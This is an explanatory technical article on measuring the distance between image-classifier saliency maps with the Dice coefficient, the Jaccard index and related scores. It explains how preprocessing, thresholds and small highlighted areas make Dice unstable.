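# Dice and Wasserstein distances between saliency maps: small highlighted areas and the cost of computation

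## What does it mean for two saliency maps to be close?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or diagnoses on a chest X-ray. A saliency map (or attribution map) is a grid of numbers used to explain one of those scores. Each number represents how much one pixel contributed to the score, and the grid is usually shown as a heat map over the picture. The many methods for producing these maps often disagree about the same picture and the same network, so researchers put a lot of effort into evaluating them. Many of the evaluations need a measure of how far apart two maps are.

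The Sørensen–Dice coefficient (Dice) and the Wasserstein distance are two ways to put a number on how close two saliency maps are. Dice measures how much the highlighted parts of the maps overlap. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, measures how far importance would have to move across the image to turn one map into the other.

The demands on these distances depend on how the maps are computed. The simplest kind, a gradient map, holds the size of the derivative of the class score for each pixel, which measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank reference image, often black, gradually blends in the real picture, adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies the total by the difference between picture and reference. Grad-CAM takes the small grids of activations ("feature maps") from the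 last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. RISE uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score for the masked picture.

A gradient map has a separate value for every pixel, but Grad-CAM computes a coarser grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) fed images of 448 by 448 pixels to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and their Grad-CAM grids were 14 by 14. Each side of the grid is 32 times smaller than the image, so at the common input size of 224 by 224 the grid is 7 by 7, and all 50,176 pixels of the finished map are computed from 49 numbers. RISE is often just as coarse. Its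 inventors ran it at 7 by 7 on images of 224 by 224, as Gomez and Mouchère (2023) report in their tutorial *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, and even that took 8,000 passes through the network per image.

### The other meaning of "saliency"

In an older line of research, a saliency map is a prediction of where people will look. The target is a fixation map, which researchers make by recording eye movements over a picture and smoothing the fixation points into a heat map. Models that make these predictions learn from gaze data. Stefani and colleagues give the example of DriverGaze360-Net, which predicts where a driver attends. They instead trained classifiers on class labels alone, extracted saliency maps, and then compared the maps with human gaze.

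Results from one field do not always hold in the other, which is easy to overlook because the two share a name and many of their metrics. A fixation map is smoothed and has no negative values, while a map from Integrated Gradients has both positive and negative values and can look like speckle. A metric that behaves well on fixation maps may not behave well on Integrated Gradients maps.

### What a distance between maps is for

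One use of a distance between saliency maps is to test stability. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, split their training images into five parts and trained five networks, each without one of the parts. For a given image, they compared the map from the network that had never seen it with the maps from networks that had. If both networks classify the image correctly, the distance ought to be small. Another test keeps the network fixed and changes the image. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, flipped, rotated and recoloured images, and expected the map to highlight the same parts of the image as long as the predicted class stayed the same. After a flip, they flipped the map back before comparing.

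Distances can also be used to compare a saliency map with a known right answer. No such answer is known for natural images, so researchers construct tasks that have one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. In one example, that object is an espresso. A good map should highlight the espresso, so the distance between the map and the region the espresso occupies measures the map's error.

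Stefani and colleagues used distances for a third purpose, to compare saliency maps with human attention. Their gaze data came from 25 people looking at birds, 20 people looking at faces, and one radiologist who read 1,083 chest X-rays. They caution that a map is not better merely because it resembles human gaze, since a network may well classify birds by something that people ignore.

Finally, some checks test whether a map changes when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that stays the same after the learned weights are replaced is little help in debugging the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed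 the same.

A saliency method does well in the stability test if the distance between maps is small, and in the randomisation check if it is large. A distance measure that gives large values for trivial differences will therefore make every method look unstable in the first and suitably sensitive in the second.

### No distance is right by definition

None of these uses requires a particular distance. Daroya and colleagues write that the right way to score similarity "is not evident a priori", and they list several measures in use. Some papers use Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree in ranking pixels by importance. Others use SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the means, variances and covariance of two images. Others use the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each map.

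Sometimes the choice of measure hardly matters. Daroya and colleagues used SSIM, tried Pearson correlation instead, and got similar results. Maps that barely change will also score as similar on almost any measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16 network, and the maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps.

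Closeness is hard to judge when a map changes in one respect but not in another. Adebayo and colleagues found that the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map after they had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation computed on absolute values reflected that resemblance. When they compared the same maps with the signs left in, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. They attribute this to the method multiplying gradients by the picture, which preserves the picture's structure while the signs get scrambled. Whether Integrated Gradients passes this randomisation check therefore depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values first.

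LIME and KernelSHAP maps can also be close by one measure and far apart by another. Both methods divide the input image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, and score each patch. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that after full randomisation of two different networks, the maps kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86, while their rank correlation was low. The patch borders depend only on the image, so they remain when the network changes, and HOG correlation stays high because it compares edges. The gap between measures can be smaller. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more than the Pearson correlation.

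*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected absolute SSIM between two maps is lowest when their covariance is zero, as it is for pure noise. Methods with noisy maps therefore get the best scores on a randomisation check that uses SSIM, and the score doesn't separate the effect of the change in the network from the effect of the noise.

Stefani and colleagues compared six pairings of network and saliency method on chest X-rays, and the ranking depended on the similarity measure. By Jensen–Shannon similarity, which treats the maps as probability distributions, the MambaLRP method came first with 0.82. By Pearson correlation it came fifth, at −0.01, and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, came first at 0.35. The researchers conclude that MambaLRP finds the right region but gets the intensities within it wrong. Another possibility is that the maps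 being compared are both spread thinly over most of the image. Two such maps overlap heavily wherever their peaks are, and their correlation can still be zero. We can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

User studies may not show which distance is the right one. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three saliency methods in an experiment with 166 participants, using questionnaires, tasks and mathematical metrics. Grad-CAM most improved people's ability to judge the classifier, Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics, and trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. This is only indirect evidence, because most of those metrics are not distances between maps.

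### What happens to a map before anyone measures it

Dice needs two sets of pixels. Wasserstein needs two grids of non-negative numbers with the same total. A raw saliency map is neither, so somebody has to convert it, and as Stefani and colleagues put it, the conversion "is not a formality". They enlarge each map to the size of the image, set negative scores to zero, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and divide by the sum. Other researchers make other choices. A grid of nine pixels is enough to see what is at stake:

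$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & -6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left pixel is strong evidence for the class and the centre pixel is strong evidence against it. There are three common things to do about the minus signs. One can set negative scores to zero, take absolute values, or add 6 to everything so that the lowest score becomes zero (which is what rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 does if nobody has removed the negatives beforehand). After division by the sum, the same map looks like this:

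| Treatment of negative scores | Share of top-left pixel | Share of centre pixel | Pixels at half the maximum or more | Top two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | top left, top middle |
| Absolute value | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2 | top left, centre |
| Add 6 to every score | 0.24 | 0 | 4 | top left, top middle |

Setting negatives to zero limits the comparison to evidence in favour of the class. The centre pixel, which had a large negative influence, becomes indistinguishable from pixels that had none. Stefani and colleagues accept this because human gaze has no counterpart to evidence against a class. Taking absolute values preserves the size of each pixel's influence but not its direction. Adding a constant is usually a mistake because it gives weight to pixels that had no influence. Here, the three pixels that scored zero end up with 31 percent of the total.

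Suppose a second map is the exact negative of this one, so that every pixel that was evidence for the class is now evidence against it. If we take absolute values, the two maps are identical and any distance between them is zero, but if we set negative values to zero, they have no highlighted pixels in common. A less extreme version of this happened to Integrated Gradients under randomisation.

The result also depends on whether the map is enlarged before or after negative values are set to 0. Enlarging the grid adds new pixels by interpolating between the old ones. Halfway between the top-middle pixel (2) and the centre (−6), the interpolated value is −2, which then becomes 0. If the analyst removes the negatives before enlarging, the same spot gets the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. Grad-CAM removes negatives first, on the small grid. For signed maps, Stefani and colleagues remove them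 after enlarging.

Scaling a map to sum to one removes its overall strength. Multiplying every number in the grid by ten does not change the table, and maps for a confident prediction and an uncertain one can come out identical. This is often intended, since different methods produce scores in different units and only the pattern is comparable. But the total is meaningful for some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the model's output. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their rescaling, to the range from −1 to 1, potentially ignores such properties.

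The last step, which Dice in its ordinary form requires, is to reduce the map to a highlighted area. A threshold keeps every pixel above some level, such as half the maximum, so the size of the area varies with the map. In the table it is one, two or four pixels, all from the same raw scores. Keeping the top *k* pixels instead fixes the size and lets the level vary. With *k* = 2, the map with negatives set to zero and the map with absolute values share only one pixel, although both come from the same grid. Top-*k* can also produce ties. After negatives are set to zero, the pixels in third and fourth place both score 1, so the choice between them is arbitrary for *k* = 3. For *k* = 5, the area has to include a pixel with a score of zero.

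The top 1 percent of a full-size, 224 by 224 map is about 500 pixels. One cell of Grad-CAM's original 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024. So if a Grad-CAM map has a single clear peak, its highlighted area at 1 percent is a blob about half the size of one cell, and interpolation largely determines the blob's outline. The top 1 percent of a gradient map has the same number of pixels, but they may be in hundreds of separate places.

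To choose a distance for their stability test, Fel and colleagues tried six on simple artificial examples, including Dice and the 1-Wasserstein distance. They report in an appendix that the Dice score was unstable when the areas of interest were small and that the Wasserstein distance required significant computation. They chose one minus the absolute value of the Spearman rank correlation, in line with earlier work. They do not say how small an area has to be before Dice becomes unstable, or how long the Wasserstein distance took to compute.

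## How is the Dice coefficient computed on a saliency map?

The Dice coefficient comes from ecology. Lee Raymond Dice published it in 1945 as a measure of how closely two species are associated, and Thorvald Sørensen arrived at the same formula independently in 1948, in work on the vegetation of Danish commons. To apply it to saliency maps, let A and B be the highlighted areas of two maps, and write |A| for the number of pixels in A:

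$$D(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The numerator is twice the number of pixels that the two areas share. Suppose A is a square of 3 by 3 pixels, and B is A shifted one column to the right. They share two columns, or 6 pixels, so D is 12/18, or 0.67. The Dice distance is 1 − D, or 0.33.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. The squares share 6 pixels and together cover 12, so their IoU is 6/12, or 0.5. IoU is also called the Jaccard index, after Paul Jaccard, who introduced it in 1901 to quantify the diversity of plants (Bădică and Bădică, 2026, *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*).

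Either score can be converted into the other. Adding |A| and |B| counts the shared pixels twice, so the sum equals the union plus the intersection, and it follows that

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{D}{2-D},\qquad D=\frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

If one pair of maps has a higher Dice coefficient than another pair, it also has a higher IoU. But a saliency method with a higher average Dice can have a lower average IoU. Suppose one method has Dice scores of 1 and 0 on two images, and another has 0.6 on both. The second method has a higher average Dice (0.6 versus 0.5) but a lower average IoU (0.43 versus 0.5).

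Pixels outside both areas have no effect on either score, which matters because they make up most of a typical image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the two squares above differ in only 6 of 50,176 pixels, so counting matching pixels would give 99.99 percent agreement. A related problem occurs in medical imaging, when a standard algorithm merges several annotators' outlines of an organ. *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)* (Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues, 2023) shows that the merged outline depends on how much background the image includes. The paper's replacement method uses distances between outlines, including the Dice distance, and removes that dependence. However, the amount of background can still affect the scores if an analyst highlights the top 1 percent of pixels, because a wider frame means more pixels to highlight.

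### Why the Dice distance can break the triangle inequality

The Dice distance (one minus the Dice coefficient) can violate the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from A to B is never greater than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. In an image of two pixels, let A be the left pixel, B the right pixel and C both. A and B share nothing, so their Dice distance is 1. The Dice distance from A to C is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3, and so is the distance from C to B, so the two add up to only 2/3. With the Jaccard distance (one minus IoU), these two distances are 1/2 each and add up to 1, the same as the distance from A to B.

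The two distances have the same numerator, which is the number of pixels that lie in exactly one of the two regions. They differ in what they divide by:

$$1-\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\,\triangle\,B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad 1-D=\frac{|A\,\triangle\,B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

A short proof that the Jaccard distance always obeys the triangle inequality goes back to Gilbert in 1972, and Bădică and Bădică extend it well beyond sets of pixels. For regions A, B and C of an image, let N be the number of pixels in at least one of them. The union of A and C has at most N pixels, so the Jaccard distance from A to C is at least |A △ C|/N. Similarly, the distance from C to B is at least |C △ B|/N. The distance from A to B is at most the fraction of the N pixels that are not in both A and B. If such a pixel is in C, it is missing from A or from B. If it is not in C, it must be in A or in B. Every such pixel therefore belongs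 to A △ C or to C △ B, so the distances from A to C and from C to B add up to at least the distance from A to B.

The first step fails for Dice because |A| + |C| counts shared pixels twice and can exceed N. In the two-pixel example, the sum is 3 and N is 2. As a result, the Dice distance understates small differences relative to large ones. It is about half the Jaccard distance for two nearly identical regions, while both distances are 1 for disjoint regions.

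Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023), in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, class the Dice distance as a semimetric, which means that the direct distance between two maps is at most a fixed multiple of the detour through a third. That multiple is 1.5, and the two-pixel example reaches it. This matters little for averaging the distances between pairs of maps, but it matters for algorithms that use the triangle inequality to skip calculations. Bădică and Bădică mention exact nearest-neighbour search and fast versions of *k*-means clustering. The Jaccard distance is safer for clustering a large set of saliency maps with such algorithms.

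### Three ways to get from scores to a Dice coefficient

Besides cutting both maps at a threshold or at their top *k* pixels, an analyst can use a "soft" Dice coefficient, which works on the scores directly and needs no cut. The choice can matter more than the maps do. Take these two maps, already scaled so that the highest score is 1:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.5\\0.3&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\1.0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

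There are several soft formulas. They all reduce to the ordinary Dice coefficient when every score is 0 or 1. Two of them multiply the scores at each pixel and differ in the denominator, and one takes the smaller of the two scores:

$$D_{\text{prod}}=\frac{2\sum p_iq_i}{\sum p_i+\sum q_i},\qquad D_{\text{sq}}=\frac{2\sum p_iq_i}{\sum p_i^2+\sum q_i^2},\qquad D_{\min}=\frac{2\sum \min(p_i,q_i)}{\sum p_i+\sum q_i}$$

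| Route | Dice coefficient of P and Q |
|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Threshold at 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Threshold at 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Top 1 pixel | 0.00 |
| Top 2 pixels | 0.50 |
| Top 3 pixels | 1.00 |
| Soft, products | 0.55 |
| Soft, products with squared sums | 0.76 |
| Soft, minima | 0.65 |

The same two maps can come out as identical or completely different, depending on the threshold. One remedy is to average the Dice scores over several thresholds. Wang and colleagues describe how the QUBIQ challenge, a medical benchmark in which several experts outline the same structure, does this with nine evenly spaced thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. For P and Q, that average is 0.52.

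Soft Dice avoids the cut, but the version with products does not give a map a score of 1 against itself. P scores 0.69 against itself and 0.75 against a black-and-white map with ones in the top row and zeros in the bottom row, so the formula rates P as more similar to the black-and-white map than to itself. Wang and colleagues show the same defect with a single pixel whose correct value is 0.5, for which a prediction of 1 gets the best score. They were training networks to outline organs and tumours, and their targets contained fractions, for instance because experts disagreed about a boundary. A loss based on products pushes predictions towards 0 and 1 even when the target is in between. Wang and colleagues propose two replacements, one of which is algebraically the same as the version with minima, and both did better than the product version in their experiments. Those experiments tested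 only the training of segmentation networks, but the defect is in the formula, so it applies to saliency maps too.

Dividing each map by its sum, as the Wasserstein distance requires, lowers the product score for P and Q from 0.55 to 0.28. Even two identical maps would then score only 0.00002 if they spread their importance evenly over 50,176 pixels. The version with minima stays at 0.65 for P and Q. On maps that sum to one, it equals histogram intersection (SIM), a standard score for fixation maps.

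The version with squared sums also gives 1 for identical maps. Its distance from 1 is the sum of squared differences divided by the sum of all squared scores, so one large difference counts for much more than several small ones with the same total. For comparing two continuous saliency maps, the version with minima seems the better default, because every unit of difference counts the same.

When one of the two maps is a black-and-white mask, such as the region that a known object occupies, products and minima give the same answer, because multiplying a score by 0 or 1 has the same effect as taking the minimum. Both penalise faint scores. A map that has 0.5 at every pixel of the object and 0 everywhere else gets only 0.67, even though all of its importance is inside the object. *Continuous Dice Coefficient* (2019) proposes correcting this by shrinking the mask's area in the denominator until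 a complete overlap scores 1. But the corrected score no longer reflects how importance is distributed inside the object. A map with one bright pixel and a trace of importance at every other pixel of the object would also score 1.

### Top-*k* intersection and feature agreement

When both highlighted areas have *k* pixels and share *s* of them, the Dice coefficient is 2*s*/(*k* + *k*), or *s*/*k*, which is the fraction of each map's highlighted pixels that the other map also highlights. The Dice distance, 1 − *s*/*k*, also satisfies the triangle inequality in this case, because the denominator is the same for every pair of maps.

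Two papers on explanations use this quantity without calling it Dice. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call the number of shared pixels the top-*k* intersection. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly, randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount, and recomputed the maps. The predicted labels didn't change. At a shift of 8, the maps before and after shared on average less than 30 percent of their top 1,000 pixels, which means an average Dice coefficient below 0.3. This held for all three saliency methods they tried: simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparison with a reference image.

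Despite this result, the maps were still recognisable. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and changed them mainly in local areas. Of their three measures, the shift in the map's centre of mass best tracked visible change, and it measures distance rather than overlap.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) define feature agreement as the number of shared top-*k* features divided by *k*, which is the Dice coefficient. They based it on interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom called the set of top features the most critical piece of information in an explanation. Of the 25, 24 said that scores from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. This is a good reason to prefer top-*k* to soft Dice when the maps come from different methods,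 because top-*k* uses only the order of the scores.

Feature agreement picks the top features by absolute value and ignores their signs. Krishna and colleagues therefore also define sign agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. A map and its exact negative have a sign agreement of 0.

A top-*k* score is hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance. Two random sets of *k* pixels out of *n* have an average Dice coefficient of *k*/*n*. For 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image this is 0.02, so even an overlap of 20 or 30 percent is far above chance. Chance overlap is much higher when the data has few features. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues used *k* = 5 on records of criminal defendants with only seven features. Two sets of five out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and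 random explanations would average 0.71. They report that feature agreement was somewhat higher on this data than most of their other measures, and this high minimum may be part of the reason.

Krishna and colleagues did not use top-*k* scores for pixels, because they considered the top pixels "not semantically meaningful". They computed feature agreement only for LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of the image, and got 0.95. For the gradient methods they used rank correlation over all pixels, which was as low as 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). They suggest that disagreement could depend on how finely the image is divided, but the patch and pixel results also come from different saliency methods, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

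### A Jaccard distance between distributions

Overlap scores have a further use in research on explanations, and it is easy to mistake for a comparison of maps. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use a continuous version of the Jaccard distance to study methods that involve randomness, such as LIME. Running such a method twice on the same input can give different scores. They ran each method 50 times per input, so that every feature had 50 scores, and estimated a smooth probability distribution from them. They then compared the distributions *p* and *q* of two features:

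$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int\max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The formula looks like the soft scores above, with a maximum in place of the union. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) proves that the corresponding formula for lists of non-negative numbers obeys the triangle inequality. But *x* here is a possible value of the attribution score, not a position in an image. The distance compares two features within the explanation of a single prediction and measures whether their scores overlap from run to run.

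A large distance is therefore desirable here because it means that one feature reliably outranks the other, whereas it is a bad sign in a stability test that compares whole saliency maps. Conti and colleagues call an explanation *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart, and they set that distance at 0.9. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, their formula implies that two features pass when their average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

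They tested this on four tabular datasets, covering diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customer churn, and left images to future work. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME. For example, with a random forest on the heart disease data, SHAP's *k* was at least as large as LIME's for 74 percent of inputs, while LIME's was at least as large as SHAP's for 36 percent (ties count for both). Another method in the comparison, DiCE, explains predictions through altered inputs and is unrelated to the Dice coefficient.

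The same procedure could run on RISE maps, which depend on random masks. It would probably give a small *k*, since neighbouring pixels in an enlarged 7 by 7 grid have nearly the same score and would be hard to rank reliably. Conti and colleagues also point out that a perfectly stable method can still be wrong, because scores that never vary are fully separable even if they have nothing to do with the model.

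## Why does Dice become unstable when the highlighted area is small?

The Dice coefficient depends only on proportions, so enlarging two maps tenfold, including the offset between their highlighted areas, doesn't change the score. But many errors in saliency maps have a fixed size in pixels. When a stability test rotates an image and then rotates its map back, the map can end up a pixel out of place whether the highlighted area is 3 pixels wide or 50. That pixel is a larger proportion of the smaller area, so the same error lowers the score more. Fel and colleagues reported the instability in a single sentence of an appendix, but a few simple examples show where it comes from.

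### Shifts

Take a highlighted square of *k* by *k* pixels and move it one pixel sideways. The old and new squares share *k* − 1 of their *k* columns, or *k*(*k* − 1) pixels, and each has an area of *k*², so

$$D=\frac{2k(k-1)}{2k^2}=1-\frac{1}{k}$$

The score is 0 for a single pixel, 0.67 for a square 3 pixels wide, 0.90 for one 10 pixels wide and 0.98 for one 50 pixels wide.

Other shapes follow the same pattern. Suppose a region has *n* pixels and spans *h* rows, and it moves sideways by *s* pixels. If the region has no gaps along its rows and the shift is small, each row loses *s* pixels of overlap, so

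$$1-D\approx\frac{s\,h}{n}$$

For a disc of diameter *d*, the loss is about 1.27*s*/*d*. For a given shift, the loss depends on *n*/*h*, the region's average thickness in the direction of the shift. A line 50 pixels long and one pixel thick has a Dice of 0.98 if it moves one pixel lengthwise, but 0 if it moves one pixel crosswise.

Dice can therefore be unstable even when many pixels are highlighted. The top 1 percent of a 224 by 224 map contains about 500 pixels. If they form a single disc, it is about 25 pixels across, and a one-pixel shift leaves a Dice of 0.95. If they are isolated pixels, as many of them may be in a gradient map, the same shift can reduce the score to 0. This may partly explain why the top 1,000 pixels in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues overlapped so little while the maps remained recognisable.

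Grad-CAM maps have compact peaks, but these peaks move in large steps. Bilinear interpolation puts every peak at the centre of a grid cell, so the smallest possible move on a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels, which is more than the width of the disc with an area of 500 pixels. A modest change in the values of two neighbouring cells can therefore leave the old and new highlighted areas with little or no overlap.

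### Single pixels and outlines

Now suppose the second region is the same as the first except for one extra pixel. The regions share *n* pixels and their areas add up to 2*n* + 1, so

$$D=\frac{2n}{2n+1}$$

If two saliency maps highlight the same *n* pixels and one map also highlights an extra pixel, their Dice score is 2*n*/(2*n* + 1). This is 0.67 for *n* = 1, 0.95 for *n* = 9 and 0.995 for *n* = 100. A missing pixel lowers the score more than an extra one because it reduces the overlap. The score is then 2(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), which is 0 for *n* = 1 and 0.94 for *n* = 9.

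In practice, two regions are more likely to differ around the whole outline, for instance because one analyst used a slightly lower threshold. The table compares a square with copies of itself that each have one of these errors.

| Width of square | Pixels | Moved one pixel sideways | One extra pixel | One pixel too large on every side | One pixel too small on every side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
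| 3 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last two columns differ a lot for the smallest square and hardly at all for the largest. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021) describe this asymmetry in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*: for the same error in the outline, Dice is higher for a region that is too large than for one that is too small. They also explain that size matters because the number of pixels on an object's boundary increases in proportion to its width, while the number inside increases with the square of its width. Boundary errors therefore make up a smaller share of a large object.

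The effect is stronger in three dimensions, which matters for saliency maps of CT scans. A cube 3 voxels wide has a Dice of 0.36 with a copy that is one voxel too large on every side, compared with 0.53 for the square.

If both maps are cut at their top *k* pixels, the two areas always have the same size, and replacing a shared pixel in one area with a pixel outside the other lowers Dice by 1/*k*. With *k* = 5, only six scores are possible, in steps of 0.2, so two methods can't differ by 0.1 on a single image, even if one is slightly better.

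### Random disagreement

A one-pixel shift of a given square always costs the same amount. Noise, by contrast, makes the score vary from one comparison to the next. Suppose two highlighted areas have *n* pixels each, and each pixel of the first is also in the second with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The Dice coefficient is then the fraction of pixels that the areas share. Its average is 0.8 for any *n*, and its standard deviation is

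$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}}=\frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}$$

This gives 0.13 for *n* = 9 and 0.013 for *n* = 900. With nine pixels, about one comparison in twelve has a Dice score of 0.56 or less by chance. With 900 pixels, nearly all scores are between 0.76 and 0.84.

Averaging over more images reduces this spread. An average over 100 images with nine-pixel areas is as precise as a single score for a 900-pixel area. But averaging does not correct the drop in scores caused by shifts and outline errors. If every map highlights a 3 by 3 square that is one pixel out of place, the average Dice is 0.67 regardless of the number of images.

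The calculation also assumes that pixels come and go independently, and in saliency maps they usually don't. Suppose the 900 pixels belong to nine patches of 100, and the second map includes or omits each patch as a whole. There are now only nine independent events, so the standard deviation goes back up to 0.13. More generally, if every pair of pixels has a correlation of ρ,

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

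Even a correlation of 0.1 between pixels raises the standard deviation for 900 pixels from 0.013 to 0.127, and adding more pixels can't bring it below 0.126. Correlation between real pixels weakens with distance, so a very large area would have a lower standard deviation than this formula gives.

Correlation between pixels is especially strong in Grad-CAM maps. When a 7 by 7 grid is enlarged, a 500-pixel area around a single peak depends mostly on the peak's cell and its eight neighbors. The standard deviation of the Dice score would be 0.018 if the 500 pixels were independent, but 0.13 if they behaved like nine independent patches. The true figure depends on how the cells vary together, but the number of pixels makes the score look far more reliable than it is.

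### Disjoint and empty areas

Dice is 0 for any two areas that don't overlap, whether they are side by side or in opposite corners of the image. Small areas lose all overlap after a smaller shift. A square 3 pixels wide has no overlap left after a shift of 3 pixels, while a square 50 pixels wide still has a Dice of 0.94 after the same shift. In an example by Reinke and colleagues, two predictions for a 3 by 3 structure are the right size but in the wrong place. Both have a Dice of 0, and only measures based on the distance between boundaries show how far off each one is.

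Two 3 by 3 squares placed at random in a 224 by 224 image overlap only about once in 2,000 tries, so almost every random guess gets a Dice score of zero. A map that misses its target by four pixels also gets zero. When all the highlighted areas are this small, the Dice scores may be mostly zeros, which can't be ranked against each other.

Dice is undefined when both highlighted areas are empty, because the formula gives 0/0. If only one is empty, Dice is 0. An analyst might reasonably set the undefined score to 1, since the two areas are identical, but a single stray pixel in one map would then change the score from 1 to 0.

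The convention for scoring pairs of empty areas can have a large effect on the average Dice. Suppose both areas are empty in 20 of 100 images, and the other 80 images have an average Dice of 0.60. The overall average is 0.68 if the empty pairs count as 1, 0.48 if they count as 0, and 0.60 if the analyst leaves them out.

The highlighted area of a saliency map can be empty. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the whole map is zero if the weighted sum is negative everywhere. A fixed threshold can also be higher than every score in a faint map. A threshold set as a fraction of the map's own maximum leaves at least one pixel unless the map is all zeros, but Dice is least stable when the area is a single pixel. If the map is compared with a known region, that region may be empty too, as when an X-ray of a healthy patient has no lesion to outline.

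### Small changes of threshold

A saliency map can even score poorly against itself if the threshold changes slightly. Suppose the map has a single cone-shaped peak of height 1. The pixels above a threshold *t* form a disc with a radius proportional to 1 − *t*, so its area is proportional to (1 − *t*)². Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 increases the area by 21 percent, and the Dice between the two areas is 0.90. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 more than doubles the area, and Dice falls to 0.62.

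These figures depend on how close the threshold is to the top of the peak, not on how wide the cone is. But high thresholds also produce small areas, so the two problems tend to occur together. The cone is a fair approximation for Grad-CAM, since bilinear interpolation gives an isolated peak roughly straight sides.

A threshold set at half the maximum is also sensitive to outliers. If noise adds one pixel 1.5 times as high as the cone, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The disc shrinks to a quarter of its area, and Dice between the old and new areas is about 0.4, although the cone hasn't changed. With a top-*k* cut, the noisy pixel would displace only one other pixel.

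### What medical segmentation adds

Much of the literature on this problem concerns medical segmentation, in which software outlines organs, tumours or cells and researchers compare the outlines with those drawn by experts. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports 37 sources of error in the use of metrics. A consortium of 62 experts identified them through a Delphi process, which uses repeated surveys to move a group towards consensus. Small structures are one source of error, because a one-pixel difference can have a very large effect on the score.

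The consortium's evidence on size consists of expert agreement and constructed examples. The examples show that the effect exists, but not how often it changes the outcome of a real comparison. There is some reason to think such problems go unnoticed. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their metrics. In 24 percent of the competitions, the organisers said they had based the choice on common practice in the field.

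Disagreement between experts makes small structures even harder to score. In one of the 2021 examples, two annotators' outlines of the same small structure differ only slightly at the boundary, yet their Dice coefficient is 0.7. An algorithm that scored 0.7 against one annotator would agree with that annotator as well as the other expert does. The same applies to a saliency map compared with a hand-drawn region. A perfect score may be unattainable, and the realistic maximum is lower for smaller regions.

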